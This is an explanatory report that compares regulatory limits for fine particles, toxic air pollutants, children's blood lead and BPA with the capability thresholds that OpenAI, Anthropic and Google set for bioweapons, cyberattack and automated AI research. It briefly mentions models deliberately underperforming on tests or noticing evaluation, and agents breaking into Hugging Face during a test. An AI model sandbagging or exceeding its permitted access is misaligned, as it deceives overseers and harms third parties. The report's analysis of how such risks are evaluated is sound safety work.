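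Barring a regulator from considering cost does not by itself lead to a very low limit. Because no level of fine particles is known to be harmless, a standard that removed all risk would have to be zero. The Court avoided that result by reading "requisite" as sufficient but no lower than necessary, which leaves EPA to judge how much protection is enough. In 2024 EPA lowered the annual standard from 12 to 9 µg/m³. WHO, which also did not count costs, had set its limit at 5 using much the same kind of evidence. WHO started from the low end of exposure in each study, while EPA looked at the average concentration in each of the main American studies and went slightly below the lowest average, 9.3.

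The American standard of 9 µg/m³ is higher than WHO's and much easier to meet. EPA found in 2024 that monitors in 119 of the country's more than 3,000 counties recorded levels above it, and expected more than 99 per cent of counties to comply by 2032.

Exceeding the standard has few consequences until EPA formally designates an area as failing it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the process in *Alliance of Nurses for Healthy Environments v. Zeldin* (2026). Each state has a year after a new standard to recommend which areas pass and which fail, and EPA must decide within two years of the standard. A state with a failing area must then submit a plan that applies all reasonably available controls "as expeditiously as practicable". Companies that want to build large new plants there must offset their emissions, and existing plants must install reasonably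 available control technology. The area normally has until the end of the sixth calendar year after designation to comply, or the tenth if it has a serious problem, and further extensions are possible.

In February 2026 the Ninth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, ruled in a dispute over another one-year extension for California's San Joaquin Valley to meet the annual standard of 15 µg/m³. EPA had adopted that standard in 1997, almost three decades earlier, and had since tightened the national standard twice.

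Industry groups and a coalition of states brought the first challenge to the 2024 standard, and after the change of president EPA joined them in asking the court to throw out its own rule. On 26 June 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington unanimously upheld the standard. The judges held that the ban on considering cost or attainability applies to revising a standard just as it does to setting one (Vargas, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*).

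The opponents have asked the Supreme Court to take the case. They argue in their petition that a single change to a standard "can impose enormous regulatory costs" by putting areas across the country out of compliance (Chemnick, 2026, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*). The standard was still in force in mid-November, according to *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026).

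Opponents of the standard have already gained time. EPA should have designated the failing areas by 7 February 2026 but had designated none. Inside Climate News' *EPA Violated Key Soot Standard in Clean Air Act, Court Rules* reports that on 17 July the district court in California ruled that the agency had broken the law and set a new deadline of 6 February 2027. EPA began the process in October, while stating that it did not think the standard should take effect. A failing area designated in early 2027 would normally have until the end of 2033 to comply. Until then its air may exceed the standard, and the law requires only that somebody eventually have a plan to address it.

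Concentrations of fine particles in the United States fell by about 40 per cent between 2000 and 2022. Rules on power stations and vehicle engines and the move from coal to gas account for part of that, but designating areas as failing the standard also seems to have had an effect. In *What Caused Racial Disparities in Particulate Exposure to Fall?* (2023), Currie, Voorheis and Walker linked census records to pollution estimates and found that pollution fell faster in areas that EPA had newly designated as failing than in areas that it had not. Because Black Americans were more likely to live in the designated areas, this explained more than 60 per cent of the narrowing of the gap between Black and white Americans' exposure since 2000. The consequences attached to the standard appear to have reduced pollution. If so, people in failing areas breathe dirtier air for each year that designations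 are delayed.

### From safe levels to the best existing controls

The same Clean Air Act originally regulated highly toxic pollutants in a separate section, on stricter terms. From 1970, EPA had to list each hazardous pollutant and limit its emissions to a level that gave "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". In twenty years the agency issued standards for only seven: asbestos, beryllium, mercury, vinyl chloride, benzene, arsenic and radioactive substances.

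The law's strictness was a large part of the reason. Many of these pollutants cause cancer, and if no dose is safe, the law's "ample margin of safety" seemed to require no emissions at all. EPA did not want to close whole industries, and it expected environmental groups to sue over anything weaker. Once it listed a pollutant, it had 180 days to propose a standard, so the easiest way to avoid the problem was not to list it. For vinyl chloride, used to make PVC plastic, EPA tried basing the limit on the best available technology. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that EPA first had to decide what level of risk was acceptable without regard to cost, and could consider cost only when deciding how much further to reduce the risk.

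In 1990 Congress amended the law to list 189 pollutants and told EPA to write standards for each type of industrial plant instead of for each chemical. Existing plants of a given type must now do at least as well as the average of the cleanest 12 per cent, and a new plant must match the cleanest similar plant. EPA may set a stricter limit if the cost is reasonable, but not a looser one. Suppose that 100 factories of one kind each emit between 2 and 50 tonnes of a solvent a year, and the cleanest twelve average 4 tonnes. If EPA sets the limit at 4 tonnes, the other 88 factories and some of the twelve will exceed it at first, but several factories already emit less, which shows that the limit can be met.

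EPA could write these rules without estimating a safe dose, and they eventually covered about 170 types of plant. EPA estimates that emissions of hazardous air pollutants fell by 74 per cent between 1990 and 2017. That figure includes cars, which other rules made much cleaner, and the comparison is less certain because records for the early years are cruder. Even so, the programme had produced seven health-based standards in its first two decades and now reached most of heavy industry. The old law seems very unlikely to have cut factory emissions as much.

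Because the best existing controls may still leave people in danger, Congress also requires EPA to assess the remaining risk within eight years of setting each standard. If the most exposed person's added lifetime risk of cancer is above one in a million, EPA must consider whether to tighten the rule. In practice, it usually accepts risks of up to about 100 in a million.

Ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment, shows why that second stage is needed and how slowly it can work. EPA set a technology-based standard for sterilising plants in 1994, reviewed the remaining risk in 2006 and saw no need for change. In 2016 its scientists concluded that the gas was at least 30 times as potent a cause of cancer as they had thought. Plants that had complied with the standard turned out to be exposing their neighbours to risks above EPA's benchmark of 100 in a million. EPA did not tighten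 the standard until 2024, and in 2025 President Trump exempted about 40 of the plants for two years.

### A threshold set by the children themselves

A standard based on the cleanest 12 per cent of factories is derived from the group it regulates. Since 2012, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has used a similar method for lead in children's blood, but it starts from the most heavily exposed children.

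Lead damages the developing brain. In 1991 CDC set a "level of concern" of 10 micrograms per decilitre of blood, above which doctors and health departments should act. Researchers kept finding harm below that level. *Low-level environmental lead exposure and children's intellectual function* (Lanphear, Hornung, Khoury and colleagues, 2005) pooled seven studies that had followed 1,333 children. A rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of 3.9 IQ points, and a further rise from 10 to 20 with a loss of only 1.9 more. The loss per microgram seemed to be steepest below CDC's level of concern.

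CDC's advisers concluded that they could not identify a safe blood lead level for children. A strictly health-based limit would therefore have been zero or close to it, and nearly every American child would have exceeded it. CDC dropped the phrase "level of concern" and instead adopted a reference value, set at the 97.5th percentile of blood lead among American children aged one to five. This was 5 micrograms per deciliter in 2012. CDC lowered it to 3.5 in 2021, after newer survey data showed lower levels.

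If 1,000 children are ranked by blood lead, the 97.5th percentile is the reading that separates the 25 highest from the other 975. About 25 children will be above that value however high or low the group's lead levels are, so they can never all exceed it. If every child's blood lead tripled, the next reference value would triple too, and 25 children would still be above it.

The share of children above the line can change between updates, because CDC holds the number fixed until it recalculates. The share can also differ from place to place, and the method has proved most useful for showing these differences. In April 2014 Flint, Michigan, began drawing its water from a river without treating it to prevent corrosion, and lead leached from the pipes. *Elevated Blood Lead Levels in Children Associated With the Flint Drinking Water Crisis* (Hanna-Attisha, LaChance, Sadler and colleagues, 2016)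 found that the share of the city's young children at or above 5 micrograms rose from 2.4 to 4.9 per cent. Far fewer children would have counted under the old level of 10, and the increase would have been harder to see.

The percentile doesn't show how high lead levels are across the whole population. In a national survey of 1976–1980, 4 per cent of young children had 30 micrograms or more. If CDC had used the percentile then, its reference value would have been above 30, more than eight times the current one, and doctors would have treated a child with 25 as normal. A child with 3 micrograms today is below the reference value but has probably still lost some IQ points, on Lanphear and colleagues' figures. Because far more children are below the reference value than above it, much of the total damage may be in children for whom it prompts no action.

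Blood lead did fall sharply, mostly before 2012. *The Decline in Blood Lead Levels in the United States* (Pirkle, Brody, Gunter and colleagues, 1994) compared the survey of 1976–1980 with one from 1988–1991. The share of children aged one to five with at least 10 micrograms had dropped from 88 per cent to 9. The paper attributed most of the decline to the removal of nearly all lead from petrol and of lead solder from food cans. Neither measure depended on any child's test result. The reference value's smaller contribution is to prompt a health department to look for peeling paint or an old pipe in a particular child's home, usually after the child has already taken in the lead.

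### Banning bisphenol A from food packaging

The EU tried a numerical limit for bisphenol A (BPA) before it addressed the source of exposure. From 2018 it allowed up to 50 micrograms of BPA to pass from plastic into each kilogram of food. Officials calculated this limit from EFSA's tolerable daily intake at the time, 4,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, assuming a 60-kilogram person who eats a kilogram of packaged food a day. They allotted a fifth of the tolerable intake to packaging, leaving the rest for other sources.

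4,000 ng × 60 × 0.2 = 48,000 ng, or about 50 micrograms per kg of food

With EFSA's 2023 figure of 0.2 nanograms, the same sum gives a very different answer.

0.2 ng × 60 × 0.2 = 2.4 ng per kg of food

Inspectors could not have enforced that limit. The regulation that the European Commission adopted in December 2024 requires tests that can detect 1 microgram of BPA per kilogram of food, which is about 400 times the limit. The Commission therefore banned BPA from plastics, can coatings, inks, glues and other materials that touch food, with a few exceptions such as the linings of very large tanks. Most products had to comply by 20 July 2026. Makers of cans for fruit, vegetables and fish have until January 2028, because they need longer to find coatings that resist acidic or salty contents.

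The Commission's choice of a ban depended heavily on whose toxicology it accepted. BfR's tolerable intake of 200 nanograms would have given a limit of 2.4 micrograms per kilogram of food, about a twentieth of the old one. The required tests could detect that amount, so inspectors could have checked compliance, whether or not manufacturers could meet the limit. The Commission instead followed EFSA, whose figure was so low that any detectable amount would be too much.

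Before the ban, researchers in a European project tested the urine of adults in 11 countries. The European Environment Agency reported in 2023 that 92 per cent of those tested had levels above those corresponding to EFSA's new limit. Most of the ban has applied only since July 2026, so such surveys cannot yet show its effect. Intake from food should fall as old stock sells out, but some exposure will continue from dust, older household goods and uses that the regulation does not cover. EFSA's limit is so low that many people may stay above it.

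The larger uncertainty is what manufacturers will use instead of BPA. By the time the EU restricted BPA in till receipts in 2020, paper makers had already begun switching to bisphenol S, a similar chemical that the EU later classified as toxic to reproduction. The food-packaging regulation also covers other bisphenols that the EU has classified as hazardous, which should prevent a switch to bisphenol S in packaging, but it cannot cover substitutes whose dangers nobody has studied yet.

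## How do AI developers decide where a dangerous capability begins?

AI developers imagine a catastrophe, such as someone killing thousands of people with a weapon that a model helped to build. They then work out which ability would make it possible and look for tests that might reveal that ability in a model. They have to imagine the harm because no such attack has happened yet. Regulators setting limits for arsenic, lead and fine particles could start from recorded harm, because these pollutants had already hurt people.

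### From a feared harm to a threshold

The steps are clearest for biological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses "severe harm", which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. In this case, the harm would come from a terrorist attack with a known pathogen or chemical agent.

The company then describes who would carry out the attack and how, which it calls a threat model. A state weapons programme can hire its own experts, but a small group usually cannot. OpenAI's lower biological threshold concerns "novices", people with only a basic technical background in the field. A lack of expert knowledge and laboratory guidance now stops them, so a model crosses the threshold if it gives them enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. Last, the company chooses tests to serve as a proxy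 for the threshold.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the same reasoning in more general terms. Google's staff analyse the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and look for the smallest set of capabilities it would need for each. They call this set a critical capability level.

Where a developer sets the threshold depends largely on which attacker it considers. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons because it considers two kinds of attacker. The first has roughly an undergraduate science degree and needs help making a weapon that others have made before. The second is a team with millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from leading universities. The team can already do ordinary laboratory work, but to design a new weapon as destructive as COVID-19, it would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.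 A model might give the first attacker all the help they need and still be of little use to the second.

OpenAI sets a capability threshold only if a danger meets five conditions. There must be a plausible path to the harm, the harm must be severe, and it must have been out of reach with the tools available around 2021. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, which excludes slow-building damage that people could still repair. Finally, OpenAI must be able to measure the capability.

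Because of this last condition, OpenAI has set no threshold for nuclear weapons, which it lists among the dangers it is still researching. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to satisfy Californian and European law, explains that much of the relevant knowledge is secret, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It also cites physical obstacles, such as access to fissile material. Only the physical obstacles are a reason to worry less about nuclear weapons, since the secrecy just prevents OpenAI from judging how serious the risk is.

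### The wording now in force

OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025. In August 2026, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, the company promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework to suit future models and the environments they work in. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that outside organisations would take part in the revision. OpenAI still applied the 2025 wording when it assessed its Astra model in September, and no new version seems to have appeared by early December.

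The three companies' thresholds are summarized below in plainer words. OpenAI has two levels in each area, High and Critical.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: enables novices to create a known threat. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes a threat from start to finish without human help | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage; or replaces the rare specialists needed for a new one | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
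| Cyberattack | High: automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws. Critical: does this for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | No threshold | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Automated AI research | High: is worth as much as a good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher. Critical: is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost; or doubles the pace of AI progress | Has substantially accelerated AI progress; or can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost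 |

Google's first row also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. In April 2026, Google added a lower "tracked capability level" for all these weapons. A model reaches this level when it creates a material risk of attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

The three companies set similar thresholds for biology. All of them worry first about people with modest skills or resources, and each threshold depends on a word the company leaves undefined ("meaningful", "significantly" or "severe"). A model that helped a biology graduate through half the steps of making a known pathogen could fall on either side of each threshold.

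OpenAI defines its cyber threshold by what a model can do to a computer system, which testers can check by giving the model a system to attack. Google defines its threshold by the harm that would result, which depends on how many criminals would use the model and how quickly defenders would repair the flaws it found. A model that could break into almost any system would cross OpenAI's threshold, but it might not reach Google's if defenders used it to fix the flaws first. Google's definition is closer to what people fear, but applying it requires forecasting the harm.

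Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattack, so a model's ability to attack computers, however great, would not by itself put it over one. The policy is meant to cover only the catastrophic risks that the company prioritizes, and Anthropic restricts cyber misuse of its models by other means. OpenAI, by contrast, will halt development of a model that reaches its Critical cyber level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

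The thresholds for automated research contain the most numbers, and the numbers disagree. Anthropic explains what it means by doubling the pace of progress with an example. If companies use three times as much computing power each year and their methods also become three times as efficient, models effectively gain a factor of 9 a year. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of such progress into one:

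9 × 9 = 81

OpenAI's Critical level calls for five times the 2024 pace. If that lasted a full year, the same arithmetic would give 9 to the fifth power, or about 59,000. A threefold acceleration would cross Anthropic's threshold if automation was plausibly the main cause. It would fall well short of the pace in OpenAI's Critical level, and whether it crossed Google's threshold would depend on how Google read "substantially".

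The companies also count different things as acceleration. Under a July 2026 revision, Anthropic's threshold is not crossed if AI tools do much of the research but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace steady. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace is not a sign of that. It admits that the threshold has been hard to put into a usable form.

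### Tests that stand in for the danger

Companies cannot measure their biological thresholds directly, because that would mean letting novices try to make a weapon with a model's help. Instead, they use proxies, safer tasks that require some of the same knowledge and skill. OpenAI decides in advance what score on these tests would suggest that a model may have reached a new level. A low score can help rule that out, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached the level, because making a weapon requires more than the tests cover. The company then consults experts, has people probe the model by hand, sometimes commissions outside tests, and reaches what it calls a "holistic judgment".

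Google runs "early warning evaluations" with alert thresholds, which are meant to be low enough that a model triggers them before it reaches a critical capability level, with a margin for progress until the next full assessment. When a model triggers an alert, staff and outside experts assess how close it is to the critical level and plan a response. If they conclude that it is still far away and the risk remains acceptable, they may raise the alert threshold. That is sensible when the alert was false, but Google's framework gives no figures for the thresholds, so nobody outside the company can check whether a particular alert was false or just inconvenient for Google.

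Anthropic goes furthest in leaving its choice of tests open. Since October 2024 it has not fixed its evaluations in advance, arguing that predefined tests may miss a new danger or raise the alarm too early. In its current policy, it concedes that it cannot yet give much detail about which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. This lets its staff use the best test available at the time, but the people who choose the test may already have a good idea of how the model will do on it.

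OpenAI's cyber assessment of Astra relied on judgement, even though cyber is the area where testing is easiest. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, and Astra did well on that too. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke through both. The Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" but does not specify how many, so OpenAI had to decide that these results were enough to meet it.

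Tests can overstate or understate how dangerous a model is. A good score on an easy proxy may exaggerate the danger, but testers may also fail to draw out everything the model can do. METR lists an intention to avoid such underestimates among the common elements of company policies, and OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound because users may later find better tools and methods. A model might also perform badly on purpose. OpenAI addresses that possibility by using a cautious upper estimate, and the biological and chemical assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on deliberate underperformance and on whether the model notices that it is being tested.

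Google can assess automated research more directly, by watching how much its models speed up its own AI research, because it doubts that anyone else will try much harder than its staff to use them this way. The same approach wouldn't work for biology, where a terrorist might try much harder than a tester to get help from a model.

The wording settles so little that the choice of tests may matter more. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, notes that the framework contains hardly anything about evaluations, so readers have to look for them in the documents OpenAI publishes with each model. The reviewer is also moderately worried about the thresholds, especially the one for cyber, because cyber is the only area where reaching a threshold triggers safeguards against a model acting on its own in ways its developer doesn't want.

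### The death toll and the threshold

OpenAI's documents suggest that the company does not calculate its capability thresholds from its definition of severe harm. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets the line for harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, which is far lower than the line in the *Preparedness Framework*, and at least a hundred times lower for economic damage. Yet its second tier for biological and chemical weapons repeats the *Preparedness Framework*'s High threshold almost word for word, and its third tier for cyberattack repeats the Critical one.

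One description could serve for both lines, because a novice who can make a known pathogen might kill 50 people or 5,000, depending on the pathogen and on luck. A company that must comply with several laws also has good reason to run one set of tests. But then the death toll only helps to choose which dangers to consider. It does not determine how capable a model may be before the risk becomes too great, whereas the lowest harmful dose of brellin did determine its tolerable intake.

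*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), the most detailed comparison of company frameworks, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in industries where failures can kill. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and evaluates risks, what it does to reduce them, and who inside the company is accountable. Scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. Hardly any company had stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate, specified the capabilities at which it would pause development, or searched systematically for dangers nobody had thought of yet.

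Those scores partly reflect the criteria used. The researchers work at SaferAI, a French non-profit that promotes quantitative risk management, and a framework built on expert judgement was bound to do badly on criteria that require numbers. The scores also cover only what companies have written down, so a careful company with a vague policy would score lower than a careless one with a precise policy. All three companies in the table above have since published new or additional frameworks. It is harder to explain away the finding that a company combining the best practice on each criterion from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52 per cent.

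### What a tolerable intake has that these thresholds lack

Toxicologists start from a relation between dose and harm when they set a tolerable intake, and WHO had such a relation for fine particles. No one has a comparable one for AI. If a model's score on a biology test rises from 60 to 80 per cent, the chance of an attack may double, or it may not change because something other than knowledge limits the attackers.

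A health agency also states how large a margin it leaves for uncertainty, such as the factor of 1,000 for brellin. OpenAI and Google leave margins too, but don't give their size. OpenAI refers to "appropriate safety margins", such as treating a model as past a threshold when the company cannot rule that out, and Google refers to a "safety buffer". Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold, measured in the computing power and efficiency that go into training. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

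Toxicologists could say much the same about their factors of 10, which are conventions, not measurements for the chemical in question. A stated factor is useful because others can dispute it. For example, BfR could identify one conversion factor in EFSA's calculation for BPA and estimate how much that factor had lowered the limit. Critics of a capability threshold can say it is too lax or too strict, but they have no calculation to correct.

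The third thing missing is a defined level of acceptable risk. EPA has a figure for the cancer risk it usually tolerates near factories, and BfR has one for the share of people its BPA limit should protect. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Google requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable". Google describes its assessments as partly subjective and says it balances safety with innovation. A reader cannot tell from these phrases whether a company would release a model that it thought had a 1 in 1,000, or even a 1 in 100,000, chance of contributing to a massacre.

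Part of this gap is unavoidable. Toxicologists can dose rats and epidemiologists can count deaths, but a biological catastrophe is rare, attackers would adapt to safeguards, and researchers may learn little about the next model from one two generations old. Only the third piece, how much risk to accept, is a choice that needs no new science. A company could publish a figure tomorrow, though it could not yet show that it was keeping to that figure.

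### Putting numbers on the risk

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued for risk thresholds, which are limits on how much danger is acceptable. For example, a developer might decide that a model must not raise the likelihood of criminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. The three researchers consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but much harder to evaluate reliably, so they recommend that companies set a risk threshold first, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They think regulators should ultimately decide how much risk the public bears.

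As an invented example, suppose that 200 people with basic training try to make a biological weapon each year, and that a successful attack kills 5,000 people on average. Each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI, and a 1 in 1,000 chance with a model without safeguards.

Extra deaths expected per year = 200 × (0.001 − 0.0001) × 5,000 = 900

Safeguards that stop 95 per cent of these people from getting the model's help would cut expected deaths to 45. If a regulator had set the limit at 10, the company would have to stop about 99 per cent of them before release. As with a tolerable intake, readers can check each step of the reasoning. But the result depends heavily on how many people try, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten. If only 20 people try each year instead of 200, the same 95 per cent safeguards leave 4.5 expected deaths, which is below the limit, and the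 company may release the model.

Running the sum backwards gives a capability threshold. To stay within 10 extra deaths without any safeguards, a model could raise each attacker's chance by no more than this:

10 ÷ (200 × 5,000) = 0.00001

A novice's chance could thus rise only from 1 in 10,000 to 1.1 in 10,000. Even if such a trial were legal, it would need more than ten million people in each group to detect that difference reliably. The company would have the same problem as the water suppliers whose laboratories could not measure PFOA anywhere near EPA's advisory level. It would have to test easier tasks with larger effects, and therefore rely on the proxies and judgements that companies use now. It could still use the calculation to work out how cautious those judgements should be.

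Cyberattacks suit this kind of work better because they happen every day and leave records of losses. One method, a Bayesian network, divides an attack into steps and makes the probability of each step depend on the ones before it. Suppose a gang has a 30 per cent chance of entering a company's network, a 50 per cent chance of spreading through it once inside, and a 20 per cent chance of then being paid a ransom. The whole attack succeeds 3 per cent of the time. If an AI model raises the first two figures to 45 and 60 per cent, the success rate rises to 5.4 per cent. An analyst can multiply this rate by the number of attacks and the average loss to estimate total losses, and can see that better protection at the point of entry would cancel much of the model's effect.

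Barrett, Murray and colleagues applied this general approach in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), also from SaferAI. They built nine models of different kinds of attack. Human experts, and language models simulating experts, estimated how an AI system with a given score on two standard hacking tests would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. A computer simulation then combined the estimates and carried their uncertainty through to the result.

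This produces something like the missing dose-response curve, with a test score in place of the dose and expected damage in place of liver disease. But in the cyber models, almost the whole link between the test score and the harm comes from expert estimates, and some of the experts are AI models whose accuracy on such questions is unproven. EFSA's panel also drew on its members' opinions for its BPA limit, but only for the last factor of two.

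Researchers can at least check the forecasts from a model of cyberattacks against the losses that companies and insurers report in later years, and correct the model where it was wrong. They would have almost nothing to check a model of biological attacks against unless such attacks became common.

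## Have nearly all frontier models crossed these thresholds?

Nearly all frontier models have crossed their developers' thresholds for biological weapons, counting those whose developers could not show that the model was below the threshold. For cyberattacks and automated AI research, whether a model has crossed the threshold depends much more on the company.

A developer can classify a model as above a threshold either because it has shown that the model has the ability or, as a precaution, because it cannot rule that out. The table separates these established crossings from precautionary designations. It also includes models that fell short of a threshold and companies that had no comparable threshold.

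| Developer | Model | Domain | Level assigned | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Known biological and chemical weapons | Past the threshold | Precautionary |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons | High | Precautionary |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Alert level, short of critical | Test results |
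| Google | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | All domains | No critical level reached | Google's judgement |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Known biological and chemical weapons | Past the threshold | Established, in Anthropic's judgement |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Novel biological and chemical weapons | Below the threshold | Anthropic's judgement |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Cyberattack | High | Precautionary |
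| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Cyberattack | Critical | Established by tests |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Automated AI research | Below High | OpenAI's judgement |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Automated AI research | Below the threshold | Anthropic's judgement, disputed |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b, open weights (August 2025) | Biology and cyberattack | Below High | Tests on a deliberately harmful version |
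| Meta | Llama 4, open weights (April 2025) | Biology and cyberattack | Below High, by implication | Meta released the weights |
| xAI | Grok 4 (2025) | Biology and chemistry | None | xAI limits behaviour, not ability |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | Open-weight models (2025) | Biology and chemistry | None from the developers | An outside laboratory could not rule out its warning level |

### Biology: crossing by default

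Anthropic made the first of these designations in May 2025, when it gave Claude Opus 4 the stricter safeguards that its policy required for a model able to help people with basic technical training make a known weapon. It had not concluded that Opus 4 had this ability. Two months later, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer, as High. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice do severe biological harm and described the rating as a precaution. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also found that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because tests before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

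These designations are hard to reverse. A company that cannot rule out an ability in one model is unlikely to be able to rule it out in a stronger successor unless its tests improve, so after one uncertain result, later models in the same line tend to be treated as crossing the threshold too. By February 2026, OpenAI was routinely rating its new leading models High in biology.

Anthropic calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not show that the risk is high either.

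The obvious remedy is a wet-lab trial, in which people do real laboratory work with and without a model's help. Anthropic supported a large one but called the results ambiguous, especially because stronger models come out before such studies finish.

### A trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a research organisation, ran a trial of this kind between June and August 2025 and published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. They attempted five tasks, such as growing cells, which together resembled building a virus from its genetic material. The researchers who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

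Only four people with a model (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) completed the core tasks, in groups of about 76 each. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The widest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with a model and 55.3 per cent without. If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 6 times in 100.

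When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The low end would mean that the models reduced the success rate, and the high end that they more than doubled it. Anthropic's threshold is whether a model "significantly" helps such people, and it isn't clear from either end of the range, or from the middle, whether mid-2025 models did.

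Anthropic's August 2026 risk report cites a 1.42-fold uplift from a study of 2025 models, probably this trial. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the AI newsletter writer Mowshowitz, does not find an uplift of that size worrying, because AI speeds up nearly all mental work. Mowshowitz would worry about a tenfold gain, and even more about people doing things they previously could not do. By that standard, the trial's most important result is that the completion rate did not rise. But the trial had only nine completions in total, so it could have missed a substantial effect.

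By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. If the older models had clearly helped novices, their successors presumably would too, and the trial would have shown that all of them had crossed the threshold. But a finding of little or no help applies only to the models tested. Wet-lab studies can therefore confirm that current models have crossed the threshold, but can hardly ever rule it out.

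### From "as if" to "has"

Anthropic has nevertheless become more definite about the threshold for known weapons. According to a news story carried by Webull, the company's August risk report still described it as acting as though its models had crossed that threshold. In September it published its *System Card* (2026), a report on its tests of a new model, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for everyone, and Mythos is for vetted users. Anthropic judged in the system card that the model *has* the ability to help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

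The company now presents as a finding what it previously assumed as a precaution, but it bases that finding on its own reading of many partial tests. No published trial has shown that a 2026 model enabled novices to succeed at realistic laboratory work.

Anthropic still judges its models to be below its second biological threshold, which concerns novel weapons. In the June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) called this judgement much less clear than before. In September, it judged Mythos 5.1 to be below the threshold too, "with some uncertainty".

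The clearest figures come from an exercise with the next model, Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them from the model's system card. Participants had 16 hours to work with the model on one of two scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare-earth elements. Graders then scored their reports. A team of bacteriophage experts wrote the best one, but no report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

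The graders estimated that people without Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports. Their equivalent estimate for reports written with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. If a working day is eight hours and the teams used all 16 hours they had, Mythos 5.2 made them about 7.5 times as fast. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have done the task in that time without it.

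Anthropic gave more weight to the quality of the ideas than to the speed. It found the model very good at searching the literature and analysing data but poor at telling which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. To cross this threshold, a model would have to replace the rare specialists who can make those judgements, so the verdict seems reasonable. Mowshowitz agrees with it but objects that Anthropic has not said what score would have changed its mind.

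The verdict also depends on few people. For Mythos 5.1, only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic reworded the threshold itself in May 2026, the month before it released Mythos 5, to "better track the threat model of concern". Mowshowitz thinks that whether a model can replace scarce experts is a sensible main test, but worries that the new wording ignores other ways a model could help someone make a new weapon.

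### Cyberattack: from suspicion to proof in weeks

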